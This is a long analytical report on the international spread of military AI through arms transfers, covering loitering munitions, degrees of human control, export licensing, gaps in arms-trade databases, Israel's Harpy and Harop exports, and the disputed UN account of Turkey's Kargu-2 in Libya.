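# The spread of military AI through arms sales and security assistance

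## How weapons cross borders, and what autonomy in a weapon means

Most armed forces get military artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons that another country designed. Fairly few states develop armed drones and guided munitions for export. Many more buy them, receive them as aid or build them with a foreign partner, and the navigation and targeting software comes with the hardware. Arms trade rules therefore strongly affect who gets these weapons and on what terms, even though governments wrote most of those rules with tanks, aircraft and missiles in mind.

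Uncrewed aircraft make up most of this trade in AI. A reusable armed drone, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper or the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, releases a missile or bomb and flies home. Specialists call this class MALE, for medium altitude, long endurance. A loitering munition is an expendable aircraft that carries a warhead and can wait over an area before diving onto a target. A one-way attack drone is also expendable, but it usually flies to coordinates its crew set beforehand, with little or no waiting.

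Drone warfare has shifted towards expendable types. *No Monopoly Left* (Goxho 2026) contrasts the American campaigns after 2001, in which a Predator might circle for hours before firing one missile at a named target, with the war in Ukraine, where two armies use up drones as fast as artillery shells. *The Uninhabited War in Ukraine*, part of a March 2026 dossier from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), ranks drones as the largest single source of casualties in that war. Price is a major reason for the shift. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts 2023) puts the price of the American Switchblade 300 loitering munition at probably around $50,000, compared with $32 million for some versions of the Reaper drone.

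### The routes

In a government-to-government sale, the supplying state is the seller. Under the American programme, Foreign Military Sales (FMS), the State Department approves the deal, the Defense Department runs it, and Congress gets notice of the larger ones. The buyer must agree to use the weapons only for agreed purposes, guard them, let American officials check on them, and not pass them on without consent. The supplier can stop the sale before delivery. Drone Wars UK, a British campaign group, reports in its running country list, *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), that Washington approved armed Reapers for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in 2020, the Biden administration paused the sale, and the UAE is still seeking them. After delivery, the supplier can rely only on the buyer's promises and on whatever the buyer still needs from it.

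In a direct commercial sale, a company signs the contract and its government grants an export licence, normally after the buyer has certified who will use the weapon and for what. Croatia's contract for six TB2 drones, worth around $95 million, also covered weapons, maintenance and training. A fleet of large drones like these needs parts and munitions for years, so a government that can refuse to license them has some influence over how the buyer uses the fleet. That influence takes time to have an effect, and it works only on weapons that need support. A loitering munition, which stays in its container until launch, needs very little support.

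Suppliers that attach conditions to arms sales can also lose customers. Several Gulf states tried to buy American MALE drones in the 2010s, but Washington's adherence to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement of 35 states that restrains exports of missiles and larger drones, stood in the way. Saudi Arabia and the UAE bought Chinese drones instead. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes China's drone sales in Africa as also being without human-rights conditions. The loss of a customer may not be permanent. IISS reports that Gulf buyers were dissatisfied with their early Chinese purchases, and Qatar agreed in May 2025 to buy eight American MQ-9Bs for almost $2 billion. Some of the Gulf states' older Chinese drones, however, appear to have ended up over Libya and Sudan.

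Under grant aid, the recipient doesn't pay for the weapons, but most of the paperwork is the same as for a sale. The donor's government decides what to give, usually within budgets and limits set by its legislature, and the recipient makes similar promises about use and onward transfer. Türkiye announced in April 2025 that it would give Bosnia two TB2s, but a tax problem then delayed them. Ukraine is a far larger case. In the summary of its 2026 Yearbook, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2026), counts at least 36 states that delivered major arms to Ukraine in 2021–25, mostly as aid. In a long war, the donor's best way to influence the recipient is probably to delay or withhold the next shipment, since that doesn't require recovering anything already delivered.

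Co-development starts earlier, with partners designing the weapon together. Their governments have to agree on how to divide the cost and work, and on who may sell the weapon to buyers outside the partnership. Shephard's *Eurosatory 2026* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Italy, Poland, Sweden and the United Kingdom signed a letter of intent in February 2026 to develop a cheap long-range loitering munition. Such a project has no single supplier to hold the buyer to account. The agreement determines how much say each partner has over later exports.

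Licensed production, a form of co-production, lets one country make a weapon that another country designed. The designer's government approves the export of the drawings, tooling and technical data. Saudi Arabia's 2023 contract for the Akıncı, a large drone from the Turkish company Baykar, includes plans to move up to 70 per cent of production into the kingdom, and the Saudi state firm SAMI has sent 300 employees to work with and learn from Baykar. The supplier can withhold engines, sensors or other parts that the licensee cannot make, but it cannot take back what those employees know, and a licensee can build on such knowledge. Russia, for example, built Israeli reconnaissance drones under licence and developed its own Forpost from them. It has released footage in which a Forpost apparently carries out a strike in Ukraine.

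Covert supply has no public approval. A leader, ministry or intelligence service decides, and the government denies the transfer or keeps quiet. SIPRI found clear evidence in 2025 of arms reaching Libya and Yemen despite United Nations embargoes. Drone Wars UK collects reports that name Iran, Egypt and the UAE as suppliers or operators of medium-altitude long-endurance (MALE) drones in Sudan's civil war, though it doubts some of the reports about Egypt.

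A covert supplier sometimes keeps the most control over aircraft after delivery, because its own people fly them. Drone Wars UK thinks that contractors probably operate the Chinese and Turkish drones at an airbase held by the Libyan National Army, a faction not known to have the skills. When UN investigators wrote to Türkiye in 2023 about TB2s in Somalia and an apparent breach of sanctions, Türkiye replied that it had sent the drones to a Turkish base in Mogadishu for its own use and had given none to the Somali authorities, which would mean there was no transfer to regulate.

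### From launch to strike

The crew of a loitering munition can launch it without knowing exactly where or when it will hit something. They know roughly what sort of target they expect, such as a radar or an armoured vehicle, and the area to search. Bode and Watts divide the flight into launch, navigation, loitering and attack, and software can take over from the operator at several points.

Navigation was the first task handed to software, and this caused little controversy. The crew enters a route or a holding area, and an autopilot flies the aircraft. An executive at AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade, said in 2020 that the operator only indicates what the camera should look at, and the onboard computer flies the aircraft there. The Polish Warmate has modes for following a set route, circling an area and flying wherever the camera points. Satellite positioning usually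 supports this kind of navigation, but jamming often makes it unavailable near the front line in Ukraine. Developers have responded with visual navigation, in which software estimates the aircraft's position by comparing the camera's picture with stored images of the ground. IISS notes that low-level flight and changes in the terrain still cause problems for this method.

The search begins over the holding area. A person can watch the video and move the camera, or software can scan the sensor data and recognise targets by comparing each object with a target profile. This is a stored description of, for example, a certain radar's frequency band or a tank's appearance. The Israeli firm Axon Vision sells a package of this kind that recognises targets automatically and can track several objects at once.

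Most of the argument about autonomous weapons is about how a target is chosen from the candidates that recognition produces. Two munitions made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) differ in how much control the operator has over that choice. With the older one, the Harpy, the crew picks an area and a set of radar frequencies, and the munition can then select and destroy a particular radar without direct supervision. The later Harop carries a camera and a two-way datalink. Its operator can set the area, redirect the munition during flight, inspect the target on video before authorising the attack, and call the attack off at the end, which is known in the trade as a wave-off.

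The next function is terminal guidance, the steering in the last part of the flight. Once an operator has marked a vehicle, software can keep the munition aimed at it as it moves. The Israeli Hero munitions already have this sort of target lock. The function matters in Ukraine because jammers can break the radio link, and terrain can block it close to the ground, just before impact. With a lock, the munition can still finish its dive. A human still chooses the target, but if the link is lost, the operator can't call off the strike when, for example, a bus pulls up beside the vehicle.

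### Four degrees of human control

Under remote control, a person finds the target, chooses it and steers the weapon to it, while software does little more than keep the aircraft steady. Under human approval (a "human in the loop"), software may search for targets and propose them, but a person must authorise the strike. Under human supervision ("on the loop"), the weapon attacks unless a person stops it in time. With no human involvement, nobody intervenes between activation and impact.

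In this field, a weapon that can work in either of those last two ways is generally called autonomous, meaning that once activated it can select and engage targets without human intervention. The term describes what the weapon can do. A single munition may offer several modes, so calling it autonomous does not establish that its crew used it that way on a given day.

A weapon without a pilot is not necessarily autonomous. A one-way attack drone may fly for hours with nobody at the controls, but if it only heads for coordinates that a planner entered, the planner chose the target, much as with a cruise missile. Autonomy also does not require modern AI. The Harpy, which IAI developed in the 1980s and 1990s, finds targets by matching radar signals to a preset band, which takes no machine learning. When Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions in 2023, they found references to AI for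 only two, Russia's Lancet-3 and Türkiye's Kargu-2. Some AI-enabled weapons use machine learning for tracking or navigation but wait for a person to approve every strike.

The value of that approval is contested. Manufacturers argue that live video and the ability to call off a strike make loitering munitions safer for civilians than the alternatives, particularly in cities. Bode and Watts reply that a commander can predict less about what the munition will meet as the area widens and the flight lengthens, and that an operator who confirms a machine's suggestions may have control that is more nominal than meaningful. They also argue that sensor-based targeting has already lowered the quality of human judgement in strikes. The point about area and time seems hard to dispute, since it follows from how the weapon works. The claim about actual strikes is less well supported, because Bode and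 Watts had only open sources, which they acknowledge reveal little about what operators do.

### Why a brochure or a wreck settles so little

IAI advertises the Harop for "autonomous platform operation" and also as a weapon with a human in the loop. These descriptions can both be true if the first refers to flying and the second to attacking. But the brochure does not show how a particular air force has set up its Harops, and Bode and Watts say that outsiders cannot verify when crews run the Harpy or the Harop in autonomous or manual modes. The camera, processor and datalink are the same in both modes. Makers also have reasons to play up both autonomy and human control, since resistance to jamming attracts buyers and human control presumably reassures the officials who grant export licences.

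Wreckage has the opposite weakness, because it is hard evidence but only of a weapon's parts. IISS describes an incident in which several Russian V2U loitering munitions reportedly circled together before attacking. The debris had brightly coloured markings on the wings, which the dossier says "may have" helped the aircraft recognise one another by camera and coordinate. A modem in a wreck is similarly ambiguous, since it could have sent an operator video or only a rough position. Whether a person approved the strike depends on a software setting and on what an operator did many kilometres away, so an investigator would need the mission data or the operator's testimony. There are also claims that Ukraine's GOGOL-M, a drone that carries smaller drones, can identify and engage targets by itself, but few details are confirmed.

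A weapon may change after the sale, so even a correct answer about what it can do can go out of date. Buyers often alter their drones. France, Italy and the Netherlands bought Reapers unarmed and armed them later, and in 2023 a software upgrade allowed the French ones to operate over home territory. Upgrades can also add autonomy. An AeroVironment official said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today", and Bode and Watts cite suggestions that the war in Ukraine could prompt the software changes that would let existing munitions find and strike targets with little supervision. IISS reports that technical updates in that war often follow within days of a new jamming method, until the hardware cannot support any more and the model goes out of service. Hardware also limits how much autonomy an update can add, because software can remove a request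 for approval but cannot supply a camera or a faster processor.

Software updates complicate export licensing. The licensing officer assesses the version on offer, with the approval step it has at the time, but the munition may stay in a depot for years and its software can change. If only the manufacturer can change the code, updates give the supplier leverage that it never had with artillery shells. If the recipient can load its own software, or buy it from a third company, the supplier may not even learn that the weapon now works differently.

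### How far the weapons have spread

The best count covers armed medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones, the type that matters least for autonomy. Drone Wars UK's *Civilian casualties continue to rise as armed MALE drones spread* (2026) reports that 54 states operated them by November 2026, up from 20 at the start of 2021 and 43 at the end of 2023. Türkiye supplied 21 of the 28 new operators in the past five years. The 54 include the countries that make their own drones, one Libyan faction, and a few owners, such as Kyrgyzstan and Turkmenistan, that may have bought theirs mainly for show.

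Growth has slowed. Drone Wars UK suggests that Baykar may have reached the limit of what it can build and maintain, that most states able to pay may already have bought, or that buyers may be waiting to see what one-way attack drones can do. If the last explanation is right, demand has moved to another weapon rather than fallen. This can't be tested with the count, because it leaves out one-way attack drones and loitering munitions.

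The figures for loitering munitions are older and rougher. Bode and Watts cited an estimate that up to 24 states had manufacturers, and found that the 24 models in their own catalogue had gone to at least 16 states (the two 24s are a coincidence). Both figures date from early 2023 and are very likely too low now. SIPRI reports that industry is producing and exporting missiles and armed drones at much higher rates than before, but the Yearbook summary does not give the number of countries that make or import the drones. Its totals of 66 suppliers and 162 recipients in 2021–25 are for major arms of every kind.

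Which country ranks as the largest supplier also depends on the measure. Small Wars Journal counts 1,959 military drones in Africa, including unarmed ones, more than half of them bought since 2020. China supplied the most, with 587, followed by Israel with 325, Türkiye with 291 and the United States with 247, of which only 29 came after 2020. But Türkiye's TB2 is in 11 African countries, more than any other model, and Türkiye has supplied most of the new operators worldwide.

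### What the databases miss

Most figures on the arms trade derive from SIPRI's Arms Transfers Database, so they depend on what it counts. According to SIPRI's *Sources and methods*, the database covers sales, gifts, production licences and leases of three months or more. It classes loitering munitions and one-way attack drones as missiles, so a search for drones will not find them. It counts other drones only if they weigh at least 150 kilograms. This excludes the Israeli Orbiter 5, which weighs 75 kilograms at take-off and can reportedly stay airborne for 25 hours, and the small quadcopters that soldiers adapt to drop grenades.

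SIPRI also measures volume in its own unit, the trend-indicator value, which is based on what weapons cost to produce. One new F-15 fighter of the type that Qatar received in 2025 scores 75 million. The unit is useful for comparing air forces, but a large consignment of cheap munitions adds little to the total, however much it affects the fighting. When several countries build a weapon together, the database credits the delivery to the country of final assembly and omits the other partners.

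Secrecy also makes transfers hard to count. SIPRI works only from published sources and marks its estimates as such. IISS has compiled 26 drone purchases by Gulf states since 2010 but could not establish the quantity for 15 of them. The available numbers may not measure the same thing. IISS lists an Emirati contract for 60 TB2s, while Drone Wars UK has a report of 20 delivered. Some covert transfers are still detected, since wrecks and seized cargoes often identify the maker. SIPRI's *Trends in international arms transfers, 2025* (2026) reports that 9.1 per cent of Iran's major-arms exports in 2021–25 went to the Houthis in Yemen, an armed group under a UN embargo.

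Governments' own reports fill few of these gaps. The UN asks states to declare their arms transfers each year to its Register of Conventional Arms, but China, France and Italy did not report for 2015. The World Peace Foundation's *How big is the International Arms Trade* (2018) notes that the register also excludes military electronics and sensors. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, the 2013 agreement on standards for arms transfers, states submitted 77 per cent of the required annual reports for 2019 and 68 per cent for 2024.

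Software transfers are the most poorly recorded. SIPRI's database excludes technology transfers and most components, and none of its weapon categories would cover software. Axon Vision has already signed contracts to supply its recognition system to an loitering munitions maker that it has not named. If that maker is abroad, the function closest to choosing a target would cross a border without being recorded in the database.

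## Israel's exports of the Harpy and Harop

Israel sold China the Harpy, a weapon that could choose its own target, about twenty years before governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the UN. Israel has since exported the Harpy and its successor, the Harop, to at least five countries, two of which have used the Harop in war.

### A radar receiver and a camera

The Harpy attacks air-defence radars, using a passive seeker that detects their signals without emitting any of its own. Air-defence crews now tend to switch a radar on just long enough to get a fix, so an attacker has very little time to strike. American forces have usually attacked radars with a fairly short-range missile fired from a fighter, and the fighter has to be nearby while the radar is on. A Harpy can circle until it detects a signal. IAI claims it can fly for up to nine hours, according to Breaking Defense's *Palladyne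 AI partners with IAI to bring Israeli Harpy, Harop drones* (2026). Bode and Watts note that if the signal stops during an attack, the Harpy can break off and go back to circling.

The Harpy's receiver can't find a radar that is switched off or show what is near one that is on. The Harop's camera lets its operator see a silent radar, a truck or a group of soldiers, as well as a civilian walking past. Unlike the Harpy, however, the Harop needs a working radio link to its operator.

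Palladyne AI, an American company that plans to build both weapons under licence, gives these figures for them and for a smaller, newer relative:

| | Harpy | Harop | Mini Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | Passive radar receiver | Daylight and infrared camera, with an operator | Camera and radar receiver |
| Range | 200–1,000 km | 200–1,000 km | About 100 km |
| Endurance | 6–9 hours | 6–9 hours | 1–2 hours |
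| Warhead | 16–32 kg | 16–23 kg | 7–8 kg |

Descriptions of the Harop differ on whether it can detect radar. Palladyne lists only the camera, while Bode and Watts write in their account of the 2020 war that the Harop is also designed to home in on radar emissions. A Harop with a radar receiver could presumably hunt radars unattended, as the Harpy does, so its classification would depend a good deal on which version a buyer has.

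### Why analysts call the Harpy autonomous

The Harpy counts as autonomous because its crew sets only the area and the radar frequencies, and the weapon selects the specific radar. Older missiles also home on radar signals, but few people call them autonomous. The Harpy searches for longer and over a wider area. A homing missile has little time or space to search, so whoever fires it normally has a particular target in mind, whereas a Harpy's crew may not know whether there is a radar in the area at all. The Jerusalem Post's *IAI, Palladyne AI to team up to sell Harpy, Harop UAVs* presents launch without prior intelligence on the target's location as one of the weapon's advantages.

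Few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar, so the Harpy's target profile is much narrower than "vehicle" or "person". But its receiver picks up the same signal from a radar beside a block of flats as from one in the desert. The commander therefore has to judge the risk to people nearby before launch, possibly hours before the strike and without knowing where the radar will be.

Some Harpys may also let a person choose which radar to attack, since Bode and Watts mention a datalink, developed in the early 2000s, that lets an operator designate targets remotely.

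In a joint press release of June 2026, Palladyne AI and IAI describe the Harpy and Harop as "designed for autonomous operation, searching for and engaging hostile targets". This is a fair description of the Harpy, but the word "engaging" is hard to reconcile with the human in the loop that IAI advertises for the Harop and that Palladyne's comparison table lists.

### The dispute over China's Harpys

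Israel sold the Harpy to China in the 1990s. According to a Voice of America report carried by DefenceTalk (2005), it sold 100 with Washington's approval. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, puts China's fleet at "as many as 100". The United States consented grudgingly, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The U.S. Factor in Israel's Military Relations with China*.

Jamestown reports that components of China's Harpys probably arrived back in Israel in August 2004, about a decade after the sale, for what looked like ordinary servicing. By December, American officials believed that Israel was upgrading the weapons. They feared it was adding sensors that could find a radar even after its crew had switched it off. IAI had developed this technology after the Chinese sale and put it into a newer Harpy, which it reportedly sold to Taiwan. Such sensors would have removed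 the main weakness of China's Harpys and taken away the simplest defence of radar crews on Taiwan, which was to switch off their radars. A US congressional commission had already warned in 2004 that the existing Harpys threatened command posts on Taiwan and American forces in the region.

Israeli officials maintained that they were only refurbishing old drones. According to FlightGlobal, citing the newspaper *Haaretz*, the Americans replied that the work used new technology the United States had shared with Israel. The classified details are still unavailable, but Israel's defence minister, Shaul Mofaz, called the work an upgrade, which favours the American account. Globes' *Harpy UAV compromise with US* (2005) quotes him as saying in March 2005 that "we'll know what the fate of the upgrade will be" once the affair was over. Refurbishing and upgrading are also hard to separate in practice,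 since a workshop replacing a ten-year-old seeker will often fit the current model.

Even a munition stored in its container for years needs maintenance, because its seeker and electronics age. China had to send parts back to the one company that could overhaul them, and while the parts were in Israel, the Israeli government could refuse to improve them, delay their return or keep them. *Israel's China, US Weapons Dilemma*, a United Press International report carried by DefenceTalk, describes an American demand that Israel confiscate the parts, while China expected Israel to honour the agreement and repair or upgrade them.

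Israel had leverage over China, and American pressure made Israel use it. The United States suspended cooperation on several long-range military projects, including Israel's part in the Joint Strike Fighter, now the F-35. The Arms Control Association attributes Washington's strength in the dispute partly to the American technology in many Israeli weapons, and notes that Israel also receives billions of dollars a year in American military aid. *Haaretz* reported that the United States also demanded details of more than 60 per cent of Israel's recent security deals with China. In SpaceWar's *US Raises Concerns About Israeli Military Sales To China* (2005), a Pentagon spokesman confirms that the two governments were discussing such sales but declines to comment on specifics.

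By late May 2005 the two sides had reached a compromise. Israel would not carry out the upgrade, and Globes expected Israel to have to compensate China. On August 12, Mofaz and the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, signed a classified memorandum on sensitive exports. Israel's ambassador in Washington described its main principle as "mutual consultation", and a Pentagon spokesman denied that it gave the United States a veto, according to the United Nations' *U.S., Israel Agree To Consult on Future Israeli Weapons Sales*. The difference may have been slight for a government that had just been shut out of a fighter programme. The Forward's *Israel Miffed Over Lingering China Flap* suggests that signing the memorandum did not immediately end the friction.

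Some Israelis thought the affair overblown. In Globes' *It's nothing like the Phalcon deal*, an Israeli defence analyst calls it unpleasant "but it's not so bad" and warns against comparing it with the Phalcon crisis. Israel had cancelled the sale of the Phalcon, an early-warning radar aircraft, to China in 2000 under American pressure. The analyst was right in military terms, since the Harpy was a much smaller system. But the Harpy dispute is more unusual as a case of control after delivery, because Washington was objecting to the servicing of weapons that China already owned.

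Control over servicing could prevent upgrades to China's Harpys, but it could not recover the ones China still held or stop Chinese engineers from studying them. China later displayed its own anti-radar loitering munition, the ASN-301, which closely resembles the Harpy.

### How Israel licenses exports, and what it publishes

Israel tightened its export rules soon after the dispute. The Defence Ministry set up a separate export control agency in 2006, and parliament passed the Defence Export Control Law the following year. A company generally needs one licence to market a weapon to a foreign customer and another to export it. The agency consults the Foreign Ministry and can suspend or revoke licences. The two stages let officials stop a sale before a company has promised anything to the buyer, which is politically much easier than cancelling a signed contract.

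The Israeli state has an interest in the arms exports it regulates. The Defence Ministry also has a directorate that promotes them, and the government owns IAI outright, according to Palladyne AI's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing to the American stock market regulator. The government therefore loses money when it refuses a licence for the Harop.

In 2017 the agency suspended the permit to export the Orbiter 1K, a loitering munition made by Aeronautics rather than IAI, to Azerbaijan. The suspension followed allegations that Aeronautics staff had agreed to demonstrate the weapon to Azerbaijani customers on a manned Armenian position. Prosecutors later brought charges, and a court order kept much of the case out of the press. The case is a rare public example of enforcement, but it concerned the conduct of a company's employees, and Azerbaijan continued to receive Israeli loitering munitions.

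Outsiders learn little about ordinary sales. The ministry publishes yearly export totals by region and type of equipment, including $14.7 billion overall for 2024. It doesn't publish individual licences or identify which country bought which weapon, and courts have heard challenges to particular exports largely in closed hearings. Israel has signed the Arms Trade Treaty but not ratified it, so the treaty does not require it to report its exports.

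The known list of customers comes mostly from the press, the buyers and researchers. Bode and Watts name China, India, South Korea and Türkiye as buyers of the Harpy, and Chile as a suspected buyer. They use SIPRI's estimate that Azerbaijan bought 50 Harops between 2014 and 2016. India also bought Harops, but press reports differ on whether a further Indian order in 2019 was for 15 or 54. When IAI announced a ship-launched Harop in 2021, it described the customer only as an Asian navy.

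### Azerbaijan, 2016 and 2020

The Harop was first widely reported in combat in April 2016, during four days of fighting between Azerbaijani and Armenian forces over Nagorno-Karabakh. Video from the area showed what appeared to be a Harop diving. Armenian officials said a Harop struck a bus carrying volunteers to the front and killed seven people. The Harop's presence seems well established, but the account of the bus strike comes mainly from the Armenian side. If that account is accurate, Azerbaijan was already using the Harop, which is best known for attacking radars, against people in a vehicle.

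Azerbaijan itself confirmed using the Harop in the 2020 war, which lasted from September 27 to November 10. Hikmet Hajiyev, an Azerbaijani presidential adviser, called it very effective. Azerbaijan appears to have aimed its loitering munitions at radars and missile launchers first. As the war went on, it used them against artillery, armour, supply lines and soldiers in assembly areas. Azerbaijan also had two other Israeli types, an estimated 80 Orbiter 1Ks and 100 SkyStrikers, and the open-source lists of destroyed Armenian equipment do not specify which type made a given strike or how much the operators left to the software.

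Armenia lost about 4,000 soldiers and a large part of its equipment. Azerbaijan broke up much of the Armenian air defence early, which made the war far easier for its other forces. A popular explanation that drones and loitering munitions decided the war is therefore partly right, but it overstates the role of loitering munitions in particular.

Azerbaijan had few loitering munitions. The three estimated stocks add up to 230, and each munition works only once. The total could be too low, because Azerbaijan also made SkyStrikers at home, but not every munition hits, and some hit trucks and jeeps. Azerbaijan's Turkish TB2 drones could return and strike again, and they could also find targets for the artillery.

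The evidence also favours weapons that carry cameras. Azerbaijan's defence ministry posted strike videos daily and showed them on big screens in Baku. Howitzer shells don't record video, so a count based on footage will tend to understate artillery's role by an amount that is hard to estimate.

Most specialists who studied the whole campaign were more measured about the importance of drones. Shaan Shaikh and Wes Rumbaugh, in *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh* (2020), stressed that much of Armenia's air defence was old. Many of its launchers were Soviet designs that could not reach a TB2 at its normal altitude. They concluded that no single weapon would revolutionise warfare and that the danger came from using several in combination. Antonio Calcara, Andrea Gilli, Mauro Gilli and colleagues went further in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), which also covered the wars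 in Libya and Syria. They argued that drones are vulnerable to competent air defence and jamming, and depend on support from other forces.

The end of the war fits that view. Azerbaijani infantry fought their way into the hill town of Shusha, largely on foot, and Armenia accepted a ceasefire within days. Loitering munitions probably helped Azerbaijan advance faster and with fewer losses. It is much more doubtful that the advance would have failed without them, given how far Azerbaijan outspent Armenia on almost everything else.

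Bode and Watts list perceived military usefulness and low price among the main reasons loitering munitions have spread. Armenia, however, has used the UN talks on autonomous weapons to call for rules on transfers.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On May 8, 2025, the day after India began air strikes on Pakistan, a Pakistani military spokesman said that his forces had shot down 25 Harops over several cities. India's defence ministry said the same day that India had attacked air-defence radars in several places and put an air-defence system at Lahore out of action, but it did not name the weapon. Pakistan admitted that one drone had got through near Lahore and wounded four soldiers.

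Both governments agree that Indian drones crossed the border and that at least one reached a military site near Lahore. The number of drones shot down is Pakistan's claim, and the disabling of an air-defence system is India's. Each government had an obvious interest in its own claim. The Jerusalem Post counts India among the recent battlefield users of the Harpy and Harop family.

India owns both weapons, which makes it harder to draw any lesson about autonomy. A radar at Lahore could have been destroyed by a Harop whose operator saw it on video or by a Harpy that found its signal by itself, and the damage would look much the same.

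### A production line in the United States

On June 8, 2026, IAI and Palladyne AI announced that Palladyne would make and market the Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy in the United States. According to Palladyne's filing, the companies have signed only a memorandum of understanding. Early coverage described an exclusive licence, but the licence depends on a fuller agreement that the companies have yet to sign.

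Under the memorandum, Palladyne gets the exclusive right to build the weapons for the US government and sell them to it, although Israel may still sell to the US government directly. Palladyne must set up an American assembly line at its own expense and pay IAI a royalty on sales, but it owes nothing up front. It also promises not to make or market equivalent products. IAI expects to supply some of the components, if the US government approves. The arrangement can last up to ten years if Palladyne reaches certain milestones. Those components and IAI's engineering support would give IAI continuing leverage over Palladyne, much as repairs once gave it leverage over China, although the customer this time would be the US government, which stopped the Chinese upgrade.

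The plan may achieve little. Palladyne has about 200 employees and moved into manufacturing only in late 2025, when it bought three companies. It first aimed to win a US Army competition for a munition that could attack air defences from more than 100 kilometres away, with a prototype contract worth $100–200 million expected in October 2026. The Army had not asked for a weapon that homes in on radar signals. Palladyne's chief executive, Ben Wolff, intended to offer the Harpy's seeker as an extra and told Breaking Defense that "maybe somebody will bite and maybe they won't".

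Palladyne also wants to add its SwarmOS software, which would let the munitions share sensor data with one another and with other aircraft and vehicles. Wolff says it can run on the existing hardware. The company's investor presentation says each aircraft in a swarm "perceives, decides, and acts autonomously, yet collaboratively". Elsewhere Palladyne says its technology enables "human-on-the-loop" decisions, which normally means that a person supervises the system but does not approve each attack. That could be a large change for the Harop, whose selling point has been that an operator picks the target. The terms Palladyne has published require American approval for the parts that IAI supplies, but they do not limit how much of the operator's role the new software may take over.

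## Turkey's Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an exported weapon attacked people without human control rests on two sentences about Libya's civil war in the 548-page *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), written by six investigators who monitored the arms embargo for the UN Security Council. The weapon was the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. The Turkish state-owned company STM makes it, and Turkish forces have used it since 2018. Bode and Watts give its weight as 7 kilograms (a Harop weighs nearly twenty times as much), its range as 10 kilometres and its flying time as half an hour, so its crew is never far from the fighting.

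### What the Panel wrote

At the end of 2019 the war had reached a stalemate outside Tripoli. The UN-backed Government of National Accord (GNA) held the capital. Khalifa Haftar's forces, known as the Libyan National Army, controlled the roads into it and most of the country's airspace. The GNA already had Turkish TB2 drones, but Haftar's Pantsir S-1 air-defence vehicles, supplied by the UAE, shot them down easily. Turkey then sent frigates, air-defence missiles, jammers and military advisers. On March 27, 2020, the GNA announced an offensive, and by early June it had pushed Haftar's forces away from Tripoli.

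According to the Panel, armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", of which it gave the Kargu-2 as an example, "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops, as did other loitering munitions. The Panel wrote that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and that this gave them "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

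Press accounts usually date the attack to March 2020, but the Panel did not date it. The Panel placed the pursuit after the GNA's breakout from Tripoli, and its list of embargo violations records that the Kargu-2 was identified on May 27. The strikes may therefore have come later in the spring, and there may have been several.

### What the Panel did not establish

The Panel did not say that any Kargu-2 attacked in an autonomous mode. A munition that can attack without a data link may still be used with one, so that an operator can watch the video and choose the target. The "or" in the first sentence also leaves open whether a Kargu or a TB2 hit a given convoy. "Remotely engaged" usually describes a strike with a person at the controls.

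The Panel also did not say that a Kargu-2 killed or wounded anyone. The next paragraph of its report mentions "significant casualties", but the phrase seems to refer to the Pantsir vehicles, since it comes straight after a mention of them and the sentence goes on to discuss how their crews used their sensors. If so, it describes lost equipment. Some readers have taken it as a hint of deaths, and James Vincent applied it to Haftar's forces in a June 2021 article for The Verge, which Petra Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case for the International Committee of the Red Cross. People quite likely died in these attacks, but the Panel did not connect any death to a Kargu.

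The evidence behind the passage is hard to judge. A footnote to that part of the report lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank papers, the Panel's own analysis and social media commentary. It doesn't mention flight logs, the munition's software or crew interviews, although the confidential sources could have supplied any of these.

It is also unclear why a crew would have needed the autonomous mode. Such a mode helps most against jamming, but in the Panel's account of this offensive, the Turkish side did the jamming and put Haftar's drones out of action. A crew within 10 kilometres of a retreating convoy may well have had a working video link.

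The Panel's list includes another loitering munition, an Israeli-made Harpy, which received much less attention. The investigators identified it on April 6, 2020, among the weapons transferred to the GNA's side, but did not name the state that transferred it. Türkiye is one of the Harpy's known buyers. If anyone launched that Harpy at a Pantsir's radar, it would be a clearer example of an autonomous weapon in Libya than the Kargu-2, though it targets radars rather than people.

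### The denials, and the older advertisements

STM denied that the Kargu-2 had attacked autonomously. Hakan Güleryüz, its chief executive at the time, said in June 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target "unless an operator pushes the button". A spokesperson later called the information in the Panel's report "speculative, unverified". In a July 2021 statement on a Kargu export, STM said operators had complete control of every mission, "limiting the platform's autonomy to navigational purposes only".

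In an earlier promotional video, however, which Bode and Watts found and date to 2018, STM called the Kargu an "autonomous rotary wing attack drone" with both autonomous and manual modes. In the video, the software appears to pick out a parked pick-up truck, which the drone then hits. Bode and Watts think STM changed its language after the Panel's report but probably not the weapon's functions. This seems right, since STM still advertised automatic target recognition afterwards, and Güleryüz himself said the software could tell people, animals and vehicles apart.

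But the old advertising is weaker evidence than it looks. The same video described an autonomous attack that begins with "entry of the target coordinates", so STM may have been using "autonomous" for a much more limited capability than the Panel's "fire, forget and find".

Ismail Demir, then the head of Türkiye's defence procurement agency, said that the Turkish armed forces have an unambiguous procedure for giving the final order to strike, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. That would answer the claim if Turkish soldiers operated the Kargus. But the Panel attributed the offensive to GNA forces with Turkish advisers, and Demir's statement does not show what procedure a Libyan crew followed.

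Independent analysts differed mainly over how much to read into the Panel's wording. Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher and one of the first to write about the passage, told The Verge that it "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but said "we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, which makes it difficult to attribute casualties to any one weapon. Kallenborn's reading is a reasonable interpretation of the Panel's words, but McDonald's position is stronger because the Panel published nothing that would let anyone check its account.

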